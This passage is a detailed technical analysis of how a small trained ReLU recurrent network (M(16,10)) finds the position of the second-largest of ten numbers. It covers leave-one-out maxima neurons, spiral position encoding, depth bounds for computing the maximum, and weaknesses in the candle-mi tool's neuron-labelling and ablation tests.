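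Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, conjectured that no shallower network could compute the maximum exactly, however many neurons it had per layer. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved this by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three. Their formula adds five terms, subtracts four and halves the result. Each term is a maximum of sums of inputs that two hidden layers can compute. If x_1 is the largest number, one of the added terms equals 2·x_1 and the other four cancel against the subtracted ones. If x_5 is the largest, all nine terms equal 2·x_5, so the subtraction leaves 2·x_5. Reusing this construction within a larger network lowers the number of layers needed for every large n.

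*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) used a computer search to show that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of twelve numbers. In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough for any n. One is not enough in general, because Mukherjee and Basu had shown that it fails for three numbers. The 2026 proof is very recent, but the paper includes two different proofs, and a proof-checking program has verified a formal version of one of them.

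| Construction | Hidden layers for n numbers | For ten numbers | Most numbers with two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | log2(n), rounded up | 4 | 4 |
| Bakaev and colleagues | log3(n - 2), rounded up, plus 1 | 3 | 5 |
| *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* | log6(n/2), rounded up, plus 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Brunck and colleagues | 2 | 2 | no limit |

Safran proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a layer of roughly n²/8 neurons to compute the maximum of n numbers, which for n = 100 means at least 1,224. Known constructions can be far larger. For ten numbers, the general formula for layer sizes in Zimmermann's *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) gives 56 neurons in the first layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second.

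Those figures come from one construction, and much smaller networks may exist. For six numbers, Zimmermann's formula gives a second layer of 315,872 neurons, but *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) uses 17 neurons in the first layer and 41 in the second.

Shallow constructions also need particular fractions as weights. Brunck and colleagues report that the original conjecture is true with whole-number weights, so the tournament then has the fewest possible layers. One of their proofs involves dividing by n!, which is 3,628,800 for ten numbers. The circuit in M(16,10) approximates a circuit whose weights are all 0, 1 or -1.

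These results all concern exact computation. A single hidden layer with enough neurons can approximate the maximum as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs, so the depth bounds can't show what a network with 95.3% accuracy must contain. They do show that the recurrent circuit computes exactly, with two neurons, a maximum that a feedforward network needs more than one hidden layer to compute.

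### Depth through time

A recurrent network that reads ten numbers is equivalent to a ten-layer network, and the running-maximum circuit makes one comparison at each step. This takes more depth than the tournament, but the circuit uses the same five non-zero weights at every step, however long the list is.

The circuit also needs only two neurons at any step. Safran cites an earlier proof that a feedforward network computing the maximum of n numbers must have a layer of at least n neurons, whatever its depth. Such a network takes in all n numbers at its first layer and has to carry those it has not yet compared through later layers. The recurrent circuit needs no neurons for this because it receives each number at the step where it compares that number with the stored maximum.

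The circuit reads its inputs in sequence, so the first number can influence all ten updates, while the last enters only the final one. This makes no difference to the maximum if the weights are exact, but if they are inexact, a maximum near the start of the list has the most time to drift.

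## From the running maximum to leave-one-out maxima

The second largest number in a list is the largest one that remains after removing the maximum. A recurrent network can't go back and remove a number, but it can keep several leave-one-out maxima at once, each skipping a different position. The list (0.5, -1, 1.2, 0.9) has four of them:

| Position skipped | Remaining numbers | Leave-one-out maximum |
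|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1, 1.2, 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1.2, 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.5, -1, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5, -1, 1.2 | 1.2 |

Skipping the position of the largest number gives 0.9, the second largest value. Skipping any other position gives 1.2.

ARC found that neurons 7, 6 and 1 of M(16,10) compute quantities of this kind, starting from the running maximum in neurons 2 and 4. After rescaling, the weights into them are approximately these:

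| | From the new number | From neuron 2 | From neuron 4 | From neuron 6 | From neuron 7 | From the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into neuron 7 | -1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Into neuron 6 | -1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Into neuron 1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | 0 |

Fifteen weights are close to 1 or -1, including the five non-zero weights of neurons 2 and 4. Rescaling explains the size of only five of the 15.

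### Neuron 7: the gap below the maximum

Let x be the number that has just arrived and S the running maximum before it, which equals n2 + n4. Neuron 7 subtracts x from S and applies ReLU:

```
new n7 = ReLU(n2 + n4 - x) = ReLU(S - x) = max(S, x) - x
```

The last step uses the identity behind the running maximum with its terms rearranged, so neuron 7 holds the new running maximum minus the newest number. When 0.9 arrives in the example list, S is 1.2 and neuron 7 holds 0.3. If the newest number sets a new maximum, neuron 7 holds zero.

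Neuron 4 stores ReLU(x - S), the same comparison in the opposite direction. M(2,2) uses a similar pair of neurons to compare its two inputs, and here the running maximum replaces x_0. Keane's notes also describe neuron 7 as a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum.

Neuron 7 also lets the network store negative numbers. No single ReLU neuron can store -1, but n2 + n4 - n7 is the running maximum minus the gap between it and the newest number, which equals the newest number whatever its sign. After the network reads -1 in the example list, neurons 2, 4 and 7 hold 0.5, 0 and 1.5, and 0.5 + 0 - 1.5 = -1.

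### Neuron 6: skipping the previous number

Neuron 6 has the same weights as neuron 7, except that it takes nothing from neuron 4:

```
new n6 = ReLU(n2 - x)
```

Neuron 2 holds the maximum one step late, so when x arrives, n2 is the largest of 0 and all the numbers before the previous one, y. The identity then gives

```
new n6 = max(0, every number so far except y) - x
```

When 0.9 arrives in the example list, the previous number is 1.2, and neurons 2 and 4 hold 0.5 and 0.7. Neuron 7 adds these to get the maximum, 1.2, and subtracts 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.3. Neuron 6 compares 0.9 with only the 0.5 from neuron 2, and because 0.9 is larger, it stores 0.

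These two values are enough to answer this particular list. Neuron 7 is positive, so 0.9 is not the largest number. Neuron 6 is at zero, so no number except 1.2 is larger than 0.9. The newest number, 0.9, must therefore be the second largest, and the answer is position 3.

### Neuron 1: skipping one position further back

To skip z, the number before y, the network needs a maximum that includes y but not z. Neuron 6 computed one when y arrived, because z was then the previous number. But neuron 6 stored this maximum with y subtracted, so the network has to add y back before comparing the maximum with x.

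The weights into neuron 1 do exactly this. Let L be the largest of 0 and every number up to y except z. Just before x arrives, the neurons hold

```
n2 + n4 = S
n7      = S - y
n6      = L - y
```

Neuron 1 adds neurons 2, 4 and 6 and subtracts neuron 7. Both S and y cancel:

```
n2 + n4 + n6 - n7 = S + (L - y) - (S - y) = L
new n1            = ReLU(L - x) = max(L, x) - x
```

The result is the largest of 0 and every number so far except z, minus the newest number.

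On the example list, the five neurons take these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| -1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The cancellation is easiest to see when 1.2 arrives. The sum over the four neurons, taken from the second row, is then 0.5 + 0 + 1 - 1.5 = 0. This is correct because neuron 1 is now skipping 0.5, and 0 is the larger of the remaining values, 0 and -1. Subtracting 1.2 gives a negative number, so neuron 1 stores 0. When 0.9 arrives, neuron 1 skips -1 instead. The sum is 0.5 + 0.7 + 0 - 0 = 1.2, and neuron 1 stores 1.2 - 0.9 = 0.3.

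### What the five neurons miss

Subtracting neuron 6 from neuron 7 cancels the newest number and gives how much the maximum falls if the network skips the previous number. This difference is positive only if the previous number is the largest, and it then equals the gap between the largest and the second largest (or between the largest and 0, if the second largest is negative). Neuron 7 minus neuron 1 gives the same quantity for the number before that, and neuron 4 gives it for the newest number.

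The five neurons can therefore register the second largest value only while the maximum is among the last three numbers. Once the maximum is further back, skipping any of those three leaves it unchanged, so neurons 1, 6 and 7 all hold the same value. The lists (1.2, 0.9, 0.5, -1) and (1.2, 0.5, 0.9, -1) both end with 1.2 in neuron 2, 0 in neuron 4 and 2.2 in each of the other three, but the correct answer is position 1 for the first list and position 2 for the second.

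In a random list of ten, the largest number is among the first seven 70% of the time. In nearly all of those lists, the five neurons end up holding only the maximum and the last number, so the second largest number has to come from the other 11 neurons.

More neurons of the same type would remove this limit. Since n2 + n4 - n7 is always the newest number, neuron 1 in effect takes neuron 6's value, adds back the number neuron 6 had subtracted, and compares the result with the next input. Another neuron could do the same with neuron 1's value and skip a position one step further back. The proof would be the same, except that L would skip the number before z.

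For a list of ten, the chain would need nine neurons, starting with neurons 6 and 1. Neuron 2 already holds the maximum of all the numbers except the last. With neurons 2, 4 and 7, the total would be 12 neurons for all ten leave-one-out maxima. ARC traces the pattern in M(16,10) only as far as neuron 1.

### What ten leave-one-out maxima leave open

Even the full set of leave-one-out maxima doesn't give the position of the second-largest number, which is the answer to the second-argmax task. For a list of ten numbers, nine of the maxima equal the largest number. The remaining one equals the second largest, and its index is the position of the largest number, which was left out.

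Swapping 0.5 and 0.9 in the example list changes the correct answer but not the leave-one-out maxima. Both (0.5, -1, 1.2, 0.9) and (0.9, -1, 1.2, 0.5) have the maxima 1.2, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.2, but the correct answer is position 3 for the first list and position 0 for the second.

The missing information is in the numbers themselves, but storing them all would not be enough, because the output layer can only form weighted sums. Suppose a network computed its scores directly from a list of three numbers. It should choose position 1 (counting from 0) for both (5, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 6). The average of these lists is (3, 2, 3.5). Because the scores are weighted sums, the scores for this list are the averages of the scores for the other two. Position 1 would therefore win again, although it now holds the smallest number.

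### A score that picks the second largest

Combining the numbers with their leave-one-out maxima does solve the task. Let L_i be the largest value in the list after removing position i, and give each position the score

```
score_i = x_i + c·L_i        with c greater than 1
```

Call the three largest values v1, v2 and v3, in descending order. Their positions get these scores:

```
largest:         v1 + c·v2
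second largest:  v2 + c·v1
third largest:   v3 + c·v1
```

The second largest number's score is v2 - v3 higher than the third largest's, and it exceeds the score of every lower number by more than that. It exceeds the largest number's score by (v2 + c·v1) - (v1 + c·v2) = (c - 1)(v1 - v2). This difference is positive whenever c is greater than 1, so the position of the second largest number then always gets the highest score.

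With c = 2, the example list and the version with 0.5 and 0.9 exchanged work out like this:

| Position | x_i | L_i | Score | x_i after exchange | L_i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | -1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | -1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The value 3.3 is selected both times, at position 3 in the original list and at position 0 after the swap. Its margin is 0.3 over the largest number (1.2 − 0.9) and 0.4 over the third largest (0.9 − 0.5).

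If c were 0, each position's score would be its own number, and the largest number would score highest. It would stay ahead as c rose, until it tied with the second largest at c = 1. The leave-one-out maximum is the largest number at every position except the largest number's own, where it is the second largest. c has to be above 1 for this difference to outweigh the largest number's lead.

The neurons in M(16,10) compute these maxima with a floor at zero, which affects the scores only if the second largest number is negative. If exactly one number is positive, its leave-one-out maximum becomes 0 instead of v2. With c = 2, the largest number then scores v1 and the second largest scores v2 + 2·v1, so the answer is still right if v1 is greater than the absolute value of v2. For (-1, -0.5, 0.3), the scores are -0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so position 2 (0.3) has the highest score, although the correct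 answer is position 1 (-0.5). If every number is negative, all the maxima become 0 and the largest number has the highest score.

The score can fail only on lists with fewer than two positive numbers, which make up 11 of every 1,024 lists of ten Gaussian numbers. It always fails on the one list with no positive number. On the ten lists with exactly one, it fails if that number is closer to zero than all nine negative ones. This happens a tenth of the time, because each of the ten absolute values is equally likely to be the smallest. In total, the score fails on 2 lists in 1,024, for an accuracy of 99.8%.

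### A full network built on this method

To use this score, a network must still have all ten numbers at the end of the list. It can do this by passing them along a row of neurons. A neuron with weights +1, +1 and -1 from neurons 2, 4 and 7, and no weight from the input, receives the previous number and stores it if it is positive. A second neuron copies the first with a weight of 1, a third copies the second, and so on. After the last step, nine of these neurons hold the first nine numbers, with zeros in place of the negative ones. The tenth number is n2 + n4 - n7.

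Together with the neurons for the leave-one-out maxima, this makes a complete network for the task:

| Neurons | Count | What they provide after the last number |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 7 | 3 | The maximum, the maximum without the last number, and the last number |
| Chain that starts with neurons 6 and 1 | 9 | The other nine leave-one-out maxima, each minus the last number |
| Row of copies | 9 | The first nine numbers, with negative ones replaced by zero |
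| Total | 21 | |

The output layer can form every score as a weighted sum of these values. For position 9, it adds the last number and c times neuron 2. For an earlier position, it adds the last number back to the matching chain neuron's value, multiplies the result by c, and adds the stored copy.

This network is right whenever at least two numbers are positive, because replacing negative numbers with zero then doesn't affect the top two. That covers 1,013 of 1,024 cases. In the other 11, the stored numbers don't distinguish between negative numbers, so the network has to break a tie among eight or more positions. Including the ties it breaks correctly by chance, its accuracy would be about 99.0%. A second row of nine neurons could store the sizes of the negative numbers and raise the accuracy to 99.8%, for a total of 30 neurons.

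ARC also built a network by hand, extending the pattern it had found in neurons 6, 7 and 1. Its 22 neurons form all ten leave-one-out maxima, and its accuracy is 99%. It is in AlgZoo's code as `handcrafted_2nd_argmax(10)`. The 21-neuron design above is close to it in size and accuracy, but that is only weak evidence that the two work alike. ARC doesn't explain how its network gets from the maxima to an answer, and it may use a different score or store the numbers differently. If the network failed on all lists with fewer than two positive numbers, its accuracy would be 98.9%, so the floor at zero could explain most of its errors.

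A handcrafted network of 22 neurons for lists of ten has 726 weights and makes about 10 errors in 1,000 lists. The trained network, M(16,10), has 432 weights and makes 47. Because the handcrafted network is larger, this comparison can't show why M(16,10) makes more errors. Sixteen neurons may be too few for 99% accuracy, or training may have missed better weights for a network of that size.

The 21-neuron design can't fit into M(16,10) unchanged, because it uses about two neurons for every position in the list. It stores all ten numbers, although the textbook algorithm needs only two values and two positions. A 16-neuron network has to use a more compact memory or make more errors, and M(16,10) may do both.

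### What ARC has not explained in M(16,10)

The leave-one-out account covers five of the 16 neurons: 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The proofs for these neurons work because each takes input from at most four others, so only a few terms have to cancel. ARC describes most of the remaining 11 as more densely connected. If a neuron takes substantial input from all 16, its ReLU's switching point depends on the whole hidden state, and its value may have no short formula.

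Each neuron has 17 incoming weights, one from the input and 16 from the hidden state, so the account gives approximate values for 85 of the network's 432 weights. Seventy of those are close to zero. The account doesn't cover the other 347 weights, including all 160 in the output layer, which determine how the hidden state becomes an answer.

ARC also hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons with neurons in its handcrafted network. M(16,10) computes two leave-one-out maxima, in neurons 6 and 1, and neuron 2 holds a third, the maximum without the newest number. As with M(4,3), we can't tell from the handcrafted network's high accuracy whether the other neurons continue the series or use some other method.

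The third gap is the unanalyzed error from weights that are only close to 0, 1 or -1. This error can affect neuron 1 more than the running maximum, because neuron 1 relies on large quantities cancelling. If its weight from neuron 7 were -0.95 instead of -1, one twentieth of neuron 7's value would remain in the sum. For example, when the running maximum is 1.2 and the previous number was -1, neuron 7 holds 2.2, so the leave-one-out maximum would be 0.11 too high.

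In ten Gaussian numbers, the gap between the largest and the second largest averages about 0.54, and the gap between the second and third largest about 0.35. An error of 0.11 could therefore change the answer when the largest numbers are close together. The error also depends on the previous number. If that number had been 1.1 instead of -1, the error would be only 0.005. In a longer chain, each neuron would pick up the error of the neuron before it and add its own.

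## How the 432-parameter network encodes position

M(16,10) has to output a position. If only zeros follow a positive number, the five neurons that ARC explained settle at fixed values within three steps and no longer indicate when the number arrived, so the other 11 must keep track of its position.

Two readers analyzed the network in early 2026 and posted their results as comments under ARC's post, with links to code. Goldowsky-Dill fitted a formula to four neurons, and Keane described how the whole hidden state changes over time. The comments are informal and not peer-reviewed, and both readers call their understanding incomplete.

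### A formula for four neurons

Goldowsky-Dill studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and looked at the recurrent input to each one. This is what the neuron receives from the previous hidden state, before the network adds the new number's contribution and applies ReLU. The formula is

```
recurrent input ≈ a(δ)·v1 + b(δ)·max(v2, 0)
```

Here v1 and v2 are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and δ is the number of steps since v1 arrived. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which can vary with δ.

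The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance in these inputs (R² = 0.992), so its typical error is about 9% of their standard deviation. On some subsets of the data, R² is nearer 0.95 and the typical error rises to about 22%.

ARC's weights lead to definite predictions for a and b. The recurrent input to neuron 6 or neuron 1 is a leave-one-out maximum. It equals v1 unless the skipped number is the largest, and then it equals v2, or 0 if v2 is negative. An exact leave-one-out neuron therefore has (a, b) = (0, 1) at one value of δ and (1, 0) at all others. If δ is 0 when the newest number read is the largest, the predictions are:

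| | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 7 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Neuron 6 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Neuron 8, if it continues the series | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Neuron 7 skips no position, so its coefficients never change. The last row is a guess, because ARC's equations don't cover neuron 8.

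For example, after the sequence 0.5, -1, 1.2, v1 is 1.2, v2 is 0.5 and δ is 0. The table and ARC's equations both give recurrent inputs of 1.2 for neuron 7, 0.5 for neuron 6 and 1.2 for neuron 1.

The high R² suggests that these inputs depend mainly on v1, v2 and δ. It doesn't confirm the table, since a neuron with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3 at every δ would fit the formula just as well. Goldowsky-Dill plotted the coefficients and noted that they change with δ "in pleasing patterns". The fitted formula would match the table only if a and b stayed close to 0 and 1 and switched at the right δ.

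Drift in the stored maximum would also change the coefficients. With the hypothetical weight of 1.02 from neuron 2 to itself, a(δ) for neuron 7 would rise from 1 to about 1.15 over eight steps. This drift would not lower R², but an error that depends on another number in the list, such as the part of the previous input that fails to cancel in neuron 1, would lower it.

Unlike ARC's circuit, the formula as written has no floor at zero for v1. This matters only until the first positive number arrives.

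The formula does not record the position of v2, which is the answer to the task. Goldowsky-Dill says that how the network tracks this position is still unexplained, and that ten neurons have not yet been examined. It is only partly clear how the weights produce the fitted coefficients.

### How a rotation can record a position

A made-up network with three neurons shows one way to store a position. When a positive number x arrives, the input weights put 2x, 0.5x and 0.5x into the three neurons. W_hh then turns the hidden state by 36° at each step, around the line on which all three neurons are equal. If x is 1 and only zeros follow, the neurons hold these values:

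| Steps since the number arrived | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0° |
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 36° |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.67 | 0.02 | 72° |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.98 | 0.33 | 108° |

The values never fall below zero, so ReLU doesn't change them. Ten steps make a full circle, and each of the ten positions in the list ends at a different angle, or phase. The output layer can give each position a weight vector that points at that position's angle. The correct position then gets a logit of 1.5, its two neighbours get 1.21, and the position opposite it on the circle gets -1.5. A larger x multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so the answer doesn't change.

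If W_hh also shrinks the state by 5% at each step, the path becomes a spiral. The phase still gives the position.

This network works for a single number. If there are several, their traces add up. For example, if one 1 arrived one step ago and another arrived three steps ago, the combined state has the phase of a number that arrived two steps ago, so the network picks a position that held neither 1. To find the second largest number, a network of this kind also needs comparisons that control which trace survives.

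### The spiral and the offset in M(16,10)

Keane reports both ingredients in M(16,10). He identifies three groups of neurons, which he calls comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons. The hidden state as a whole moves along a spiral, and the output weights turn its phase into logits for the positions.

The network must also know which of two positions held the larger number. Suppose the two largest numbers are at positions 3 and 7. If the largest came first, the answer is 7, and if the second largest came first, the answer is 3. Keane found that the main spiral has the same shape in both cases, and that the final hidden states differ by a smaller vector, which he calls an offset. With m for the position of the largest number and s for that of the second largest, he writes

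```
h(largest first) = h(second largest first) + f(m) - f(s)
```

Here f assigns one vector to each position. A list of ten has 45 pairs of positions, and the formula describes the offsets for all of them with ten vectors. The output weights turn the offset into a lower score for the largest number's position and a higher score for the second largest's. Swapping the positions of these two numbers changes the sign of the offset.

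The offset is about a quarter of the size of the main spiral and varies mainly in two dimensions, tracing an approximate spiral of its own. Keane compared the two spirals using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The offset's first direction nearly matches the main spiral's second, with a cosine of 0.92 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), and its second matches the main spiral's first less closely, with a cosine of 0.67. Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.25, so the spirals seem to share a plane.

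When the spirals are compared position by position, however, their correlation is only 0.04. Two circular motions in the same plane can be uncorrelated if one runs a quarter turn ahead of the other. Adding a vector perpendicular to the state and a quarter of its length would rotate the state by about 14° and hardly change its length, so such an offset could correct the phase.

A phase correction can't be the full explanation. In the three-neuron network, only neighbouring positions can be nearly tied for the highest logit, so a turn of 14° could never switch the answer between positions 3 and 7. A third dimension would allow more switches, but not all of them. The possible directions of a three-dimensional state form a sphere, on which each position has the highest logit in one region. Ten regions on a sphere can share at most 24 borders, so a small offset could switch the answer directly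 for at most 24 of the 45 pairs of positions. M(16,10) must therefore use more than three dimensions across all pairs, have much larger offsets for some pairs, or fail on some pairs.

### Turning the network into linear operators

Keane then tried to derive the final hidden state from the weights. He recorded which neurons are active at each step and found that this pattern is quite stable after a number arrives. As in the region-by-region analysis of small networks, he could mask W_hh at each step by setting the rows of inactive neurons to zero. Multiplying the masked matrices gives a single linear operator that covers many steps.

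Neurons 2 and 4 show why the masking matters. Their part of W_hh, before and after masking, is

```
unmasked: ( +1  +1 )      neuron 4 off: ( +1  +1 )
          ( -1  -1 )                    (  0   0 )
```

Squaring the unmasked matrix gives zero, which also shows that the pair has no lasting memory without ReLU. Squaring the masked matrix leaves it unchanged, so the same matrix describes any number of steps after a maximum arrives. It puts the sum of the two neurons into neuron 2 and keeps it there.

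For the whole network, Keane's calculation uses only the two largest numbers, with the rest of the list at zero. Call the one that arrives first u and the other one v:

```
state when v arrives = ReLU(u·w_gap + v·W_hi)
final state          = Φ · (state when v arrives)
```

The vector w_gap gives the contribution per unit of u to the neurons' inputs when v arrives, and it depends on the gap between the two positions. One vector per gap is enough because the network has no biases, so doubling a positive u doubles its contribution. Φ is the product of the masked matrices for the steps after v. It differs for every pair of positions and for each of the two orders, so a list of ten has 90 operators.

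*Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory* (2025) applies the same idea to the Almost-Linear RNN, a recurrent network that lets users choose how much of the recurrence is nonlinear. Because this network is linear within each activation pattern, researchers can directly calculate its fixed points (states that an update leaves unchanged) and their stability. M(16,10) has no setting for the amount of nonlinearity and applies ReLU to all 16 of its neurons.

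### Growth and dimensions in the two orders

Keane describes the operators with these figures:

| | Largest number first | Second largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius of Φ | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Spectral gap | small | larger |
| Share of logit variance | 94–98% from the top three singular values | 87–93% from the top singular value alone |

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a direction that it maps onto itself. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. When a matrix is applied repeatedly, every state eventually fades if the spectral radius is below 1, and some states grow if it is above 1. The masked matrix for neurons 2 and 4 has a spectral radius of exactly 1, which a memory needs to keep a stored value from fading or growing.

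The spectral gap is the difference in size between the largest eigenvalue and the next. One direction soon dominates if the gap is large, but several persist together if it is small. A rotation has a pair of complex eigenvalues of equal size, so there is no gap between them. The small gap in the largest-first order therefore fits a rotating state better than the larger gap in the other order.

Keane concludes that the dynamics in the two orders are quite different. The contrast is clear, but the sizes are hard to interpret because the operators cover different numbers of steps. For example, a spectral radius of 2.91 means growth of about 14% per step if the operator covers eight steps, but about 71% if it covers two.

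The network also applies each Φ only once, and a single application can lengthen a state even if the spectral radius is 1. The masked matrix for neurons 2 and 4 turns (1, 1), of length 1.41, into (2, 0), of length 2. The main spiral can therefore have the same shape in both orders even if the spectral radii differ, since the eigenvalues also describe directions that the hidden state may never take.

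A matrix's singular values are the factors by which a single application stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. Each one's share of the variance is its square divided by the sum of all the squares, so singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5 would give the first about 88%. The product W_oh Φ maps the state after v arrives directly to the logits. Keane computed its singular values and found that it has effectively two or three dimensions.

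This is limited evidence about how the network encodes position. Each operator belongs to one pair of positions in one order, so the correct answer is the same for every state it acts on. One dimension is enough to produce a fixed set of logits in which the correct position has the highest value. Explaining how the network encodes position would require showing how the operators change from one pair to the next and how the numbers in the list select the right activation pattern.

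### Whether the accounts compete

Keane's comparators behave in the way that leave-one-out maxima predict. He observed that when the second largest number comes first, ReLU sets all the comparators to zero as the largest arrives. When the largest comes first, the comparators show a different on-off pattern for each gap between the two numbers. ARC's equations for neurons 7, 6 and 1 give these patterns at the moment when the later of the two numbers arrives, provided both are positive:

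| Order | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first, gap of 1 | on | off | on |
| Largest first, gap of 2 | on | on | off |
| Largest first, gap of 3 or more | on | on | on |
| Second largest first | off | off | off |

A new largest number switches off all three neurons, while a new second largest switches off only a neuron that skips the position of the largest.

ARC started from the weights and Keane from the network's behaviour, so this agreement is good evidence for both. The three neurons distinguish gaps of 1 and 2 but give the same pattern for gaps of 3 to 9. If every gap has its own pattern, as Keane reports, at least three other neurons must distinguish those seven gaps.

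Keane later wrote that changing the positions and sizes of the two numbers rarely switches a neuron on or off. This is hard to reconcile with every gap having a different pattern, unless most of the switching happens at the step when the second number arrives.

The accounts do disagree about how the network stores positions for longer than three steps. In a full series of leave-one-out neurons, each position has its own neuron. After a single positive number followed by zeros, one neuron in the series would be at zero at any step while the others stayed on, and the zero would move one place along the series with each step. The patterns for different delays would all be equally far apart, and nine of them would span eight dimensions. Keane instead describes the offset with about two dimensions.

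The spiral has more support on this point, because a full series would leave few of the 16 neurons to serve as wave and bridge neurons. Neuron 8 may extend the series by one position, and Goldowsky-Dill's coefficients for it could show whether it does. The network most likely uses a mix of mechanisms, with neurons 2 and 4 storing the maximum, the comparators detecting how each new number ranks, and the wave neurons tracking time.

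Nobody has shown how the comparators act on the wave neurons, so the spiral doesn't explain why the traces of the other eight numbers don't drown out the trace of the second largest. Keane obtained the spiral and the offset by observing the running network. When Hilton asked for an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights, Keane replied with the operators, which cover only lists with two non-zero numbers. He also admitted early on that his description was long and involved some hand-waving.

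Later work has produced tools for studying such questions but no new explanation of M(16,10). The library *candle-mi 0.1.14* includes routines for rescaling and for linear regions, as well as tools that remove neurons from AlgZoo networks and probe what each neuron computes.

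## Testing whether an account of the network is right

A neuron's values can rise and fall with the running maximum even if the neuron computes something else or the rest of the network never uses it. Researchers can use increasingly demanding tests to check whether the neuron computes the running maximum and the network uses it. They can measure the correlation, remove the neuron, overwrite its value with one from another list, and finally try to replace the network with a program.

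### Matching neurons to reference signals

candle-mi includes a routine that labels the neurons of an AlgZoo network automatically. It runs random lists through the network and records each neuron's value after the last number. From the same lists it computes a set of reference signals, such as the largest number. Each neuron gets the label of the signal it correlates with most strongly, ignoring the sign, or "Unknown" if that correlation is below 0.8. For lists of ten there are 95 signals, 90 of which compare one position with another.

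The documentation defines one of the labels, "LeaveOneOutMax", as the largest value that remains after removing some position, but the code subtracts the last number from the largest number in the whole list (or from 0, if that is larger). A comment in the code describes this as "max of all minus last element", which could also mean the maximum of all the elements except the last.

That signal is exactly what neuron 7 of M(16,10) holds, and neuron 7 skips no position. Neuron 2 does end up with a leave-one-out maximum, the largest number apart from the last, but the routine would label it a running maximum. If the weights were exactly the round numbers that ARC gives, a direct calculation shows that the labels would be:

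| Neuron | Value after the last number | Label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Maximum without the last number | RunningMax | 0.91 |
| 4 | Amount by which the last number raised the maximum | MaxIncrement | 1.00 |
| 7 | Maximum, minus the last number | LeaveOneOutMax | 1.00 |
| 6 | Maximum without the ninth number, minus the last | LeaveOneOutMax | 0.99 |
| 1 | Maximum without the eighth number, minus the last | LeaveOneOutMax | 0.99 |
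| Made-up neuron without memory | ReLU(-x), where x is the last number | LeaveOneOutMax | 0.87 |

The made-up neuron in the last row has an input weight of -1 and no input from the hidden state, so it has no information about any maximum. It still passes the threshold because candle-mi draws its test inputs uniformly from between -3 and 3. The largest of ten such numbers is nearly always close to 3, so the maximum minus the last number depends almost entirely on the last number. The network was trained on Gaussian inputs, where the maximum varies more relative to the other numbers. On those inputs, the neuron's correlation would be about 0.77 and its label would be "Unknown".

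The other labels have similar weaknesses. The documentation defines a running maximum as a property of every step, but the routine checks only the last step. The signal for a running minimum replaces negative values with zero, so for a list of ten numbers it is zero unless all ten are positive, which happens once in 1,024 lists. A neuron that stored the minimum as a positive number by changing its sign would not match this signal.

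A more careful correlation test would use lists on which the competing descriptions differ. Neurons 6 and 7 should hold the same value unless the ninth number is the largest in the list. The ninth number is the largest in only a tenth of random lists, which is why the overall correlation is so high. On those lists, neuron 7 should exceed neuron 6, and a tester can check whether the difference has the predicted size.

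### Removing a neuron

Ablation removes a neuron's value to test whether the network uses it, which a correlation can't show. A second routine in candle-mi sets one neuron to zero at every step, measures the change in accuracy, and classifies the neuron as critical or redundant.

Keane found that almost all ablations of M(16,10) reduce its accuracy dramatically and concluded that the network uses all of its neurons. This is evidence that the 11 neurons ARC hasn't explained matter to the network's accuracy, so even an accurate account of the other five (neurons 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7) can't be close to a full account of the network.

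Ablation reveals much less about what a neuron computes. Suppose a tester sets neuron 4 to zero throughout. With exact weights, neuron 2 receives only its own value and neuron 4's, and it starts at zero, so it stays at zero too. The three comparators then have no maximum to compare with:

```
new n7 = ReLU(0 - x)             = ReLU(-x)
new n6 = ReLU(0 - x)             = ReLU(-x)
new n1 = ReLU(0 + n6 - n7 - x)   = ReLU(-x)
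```

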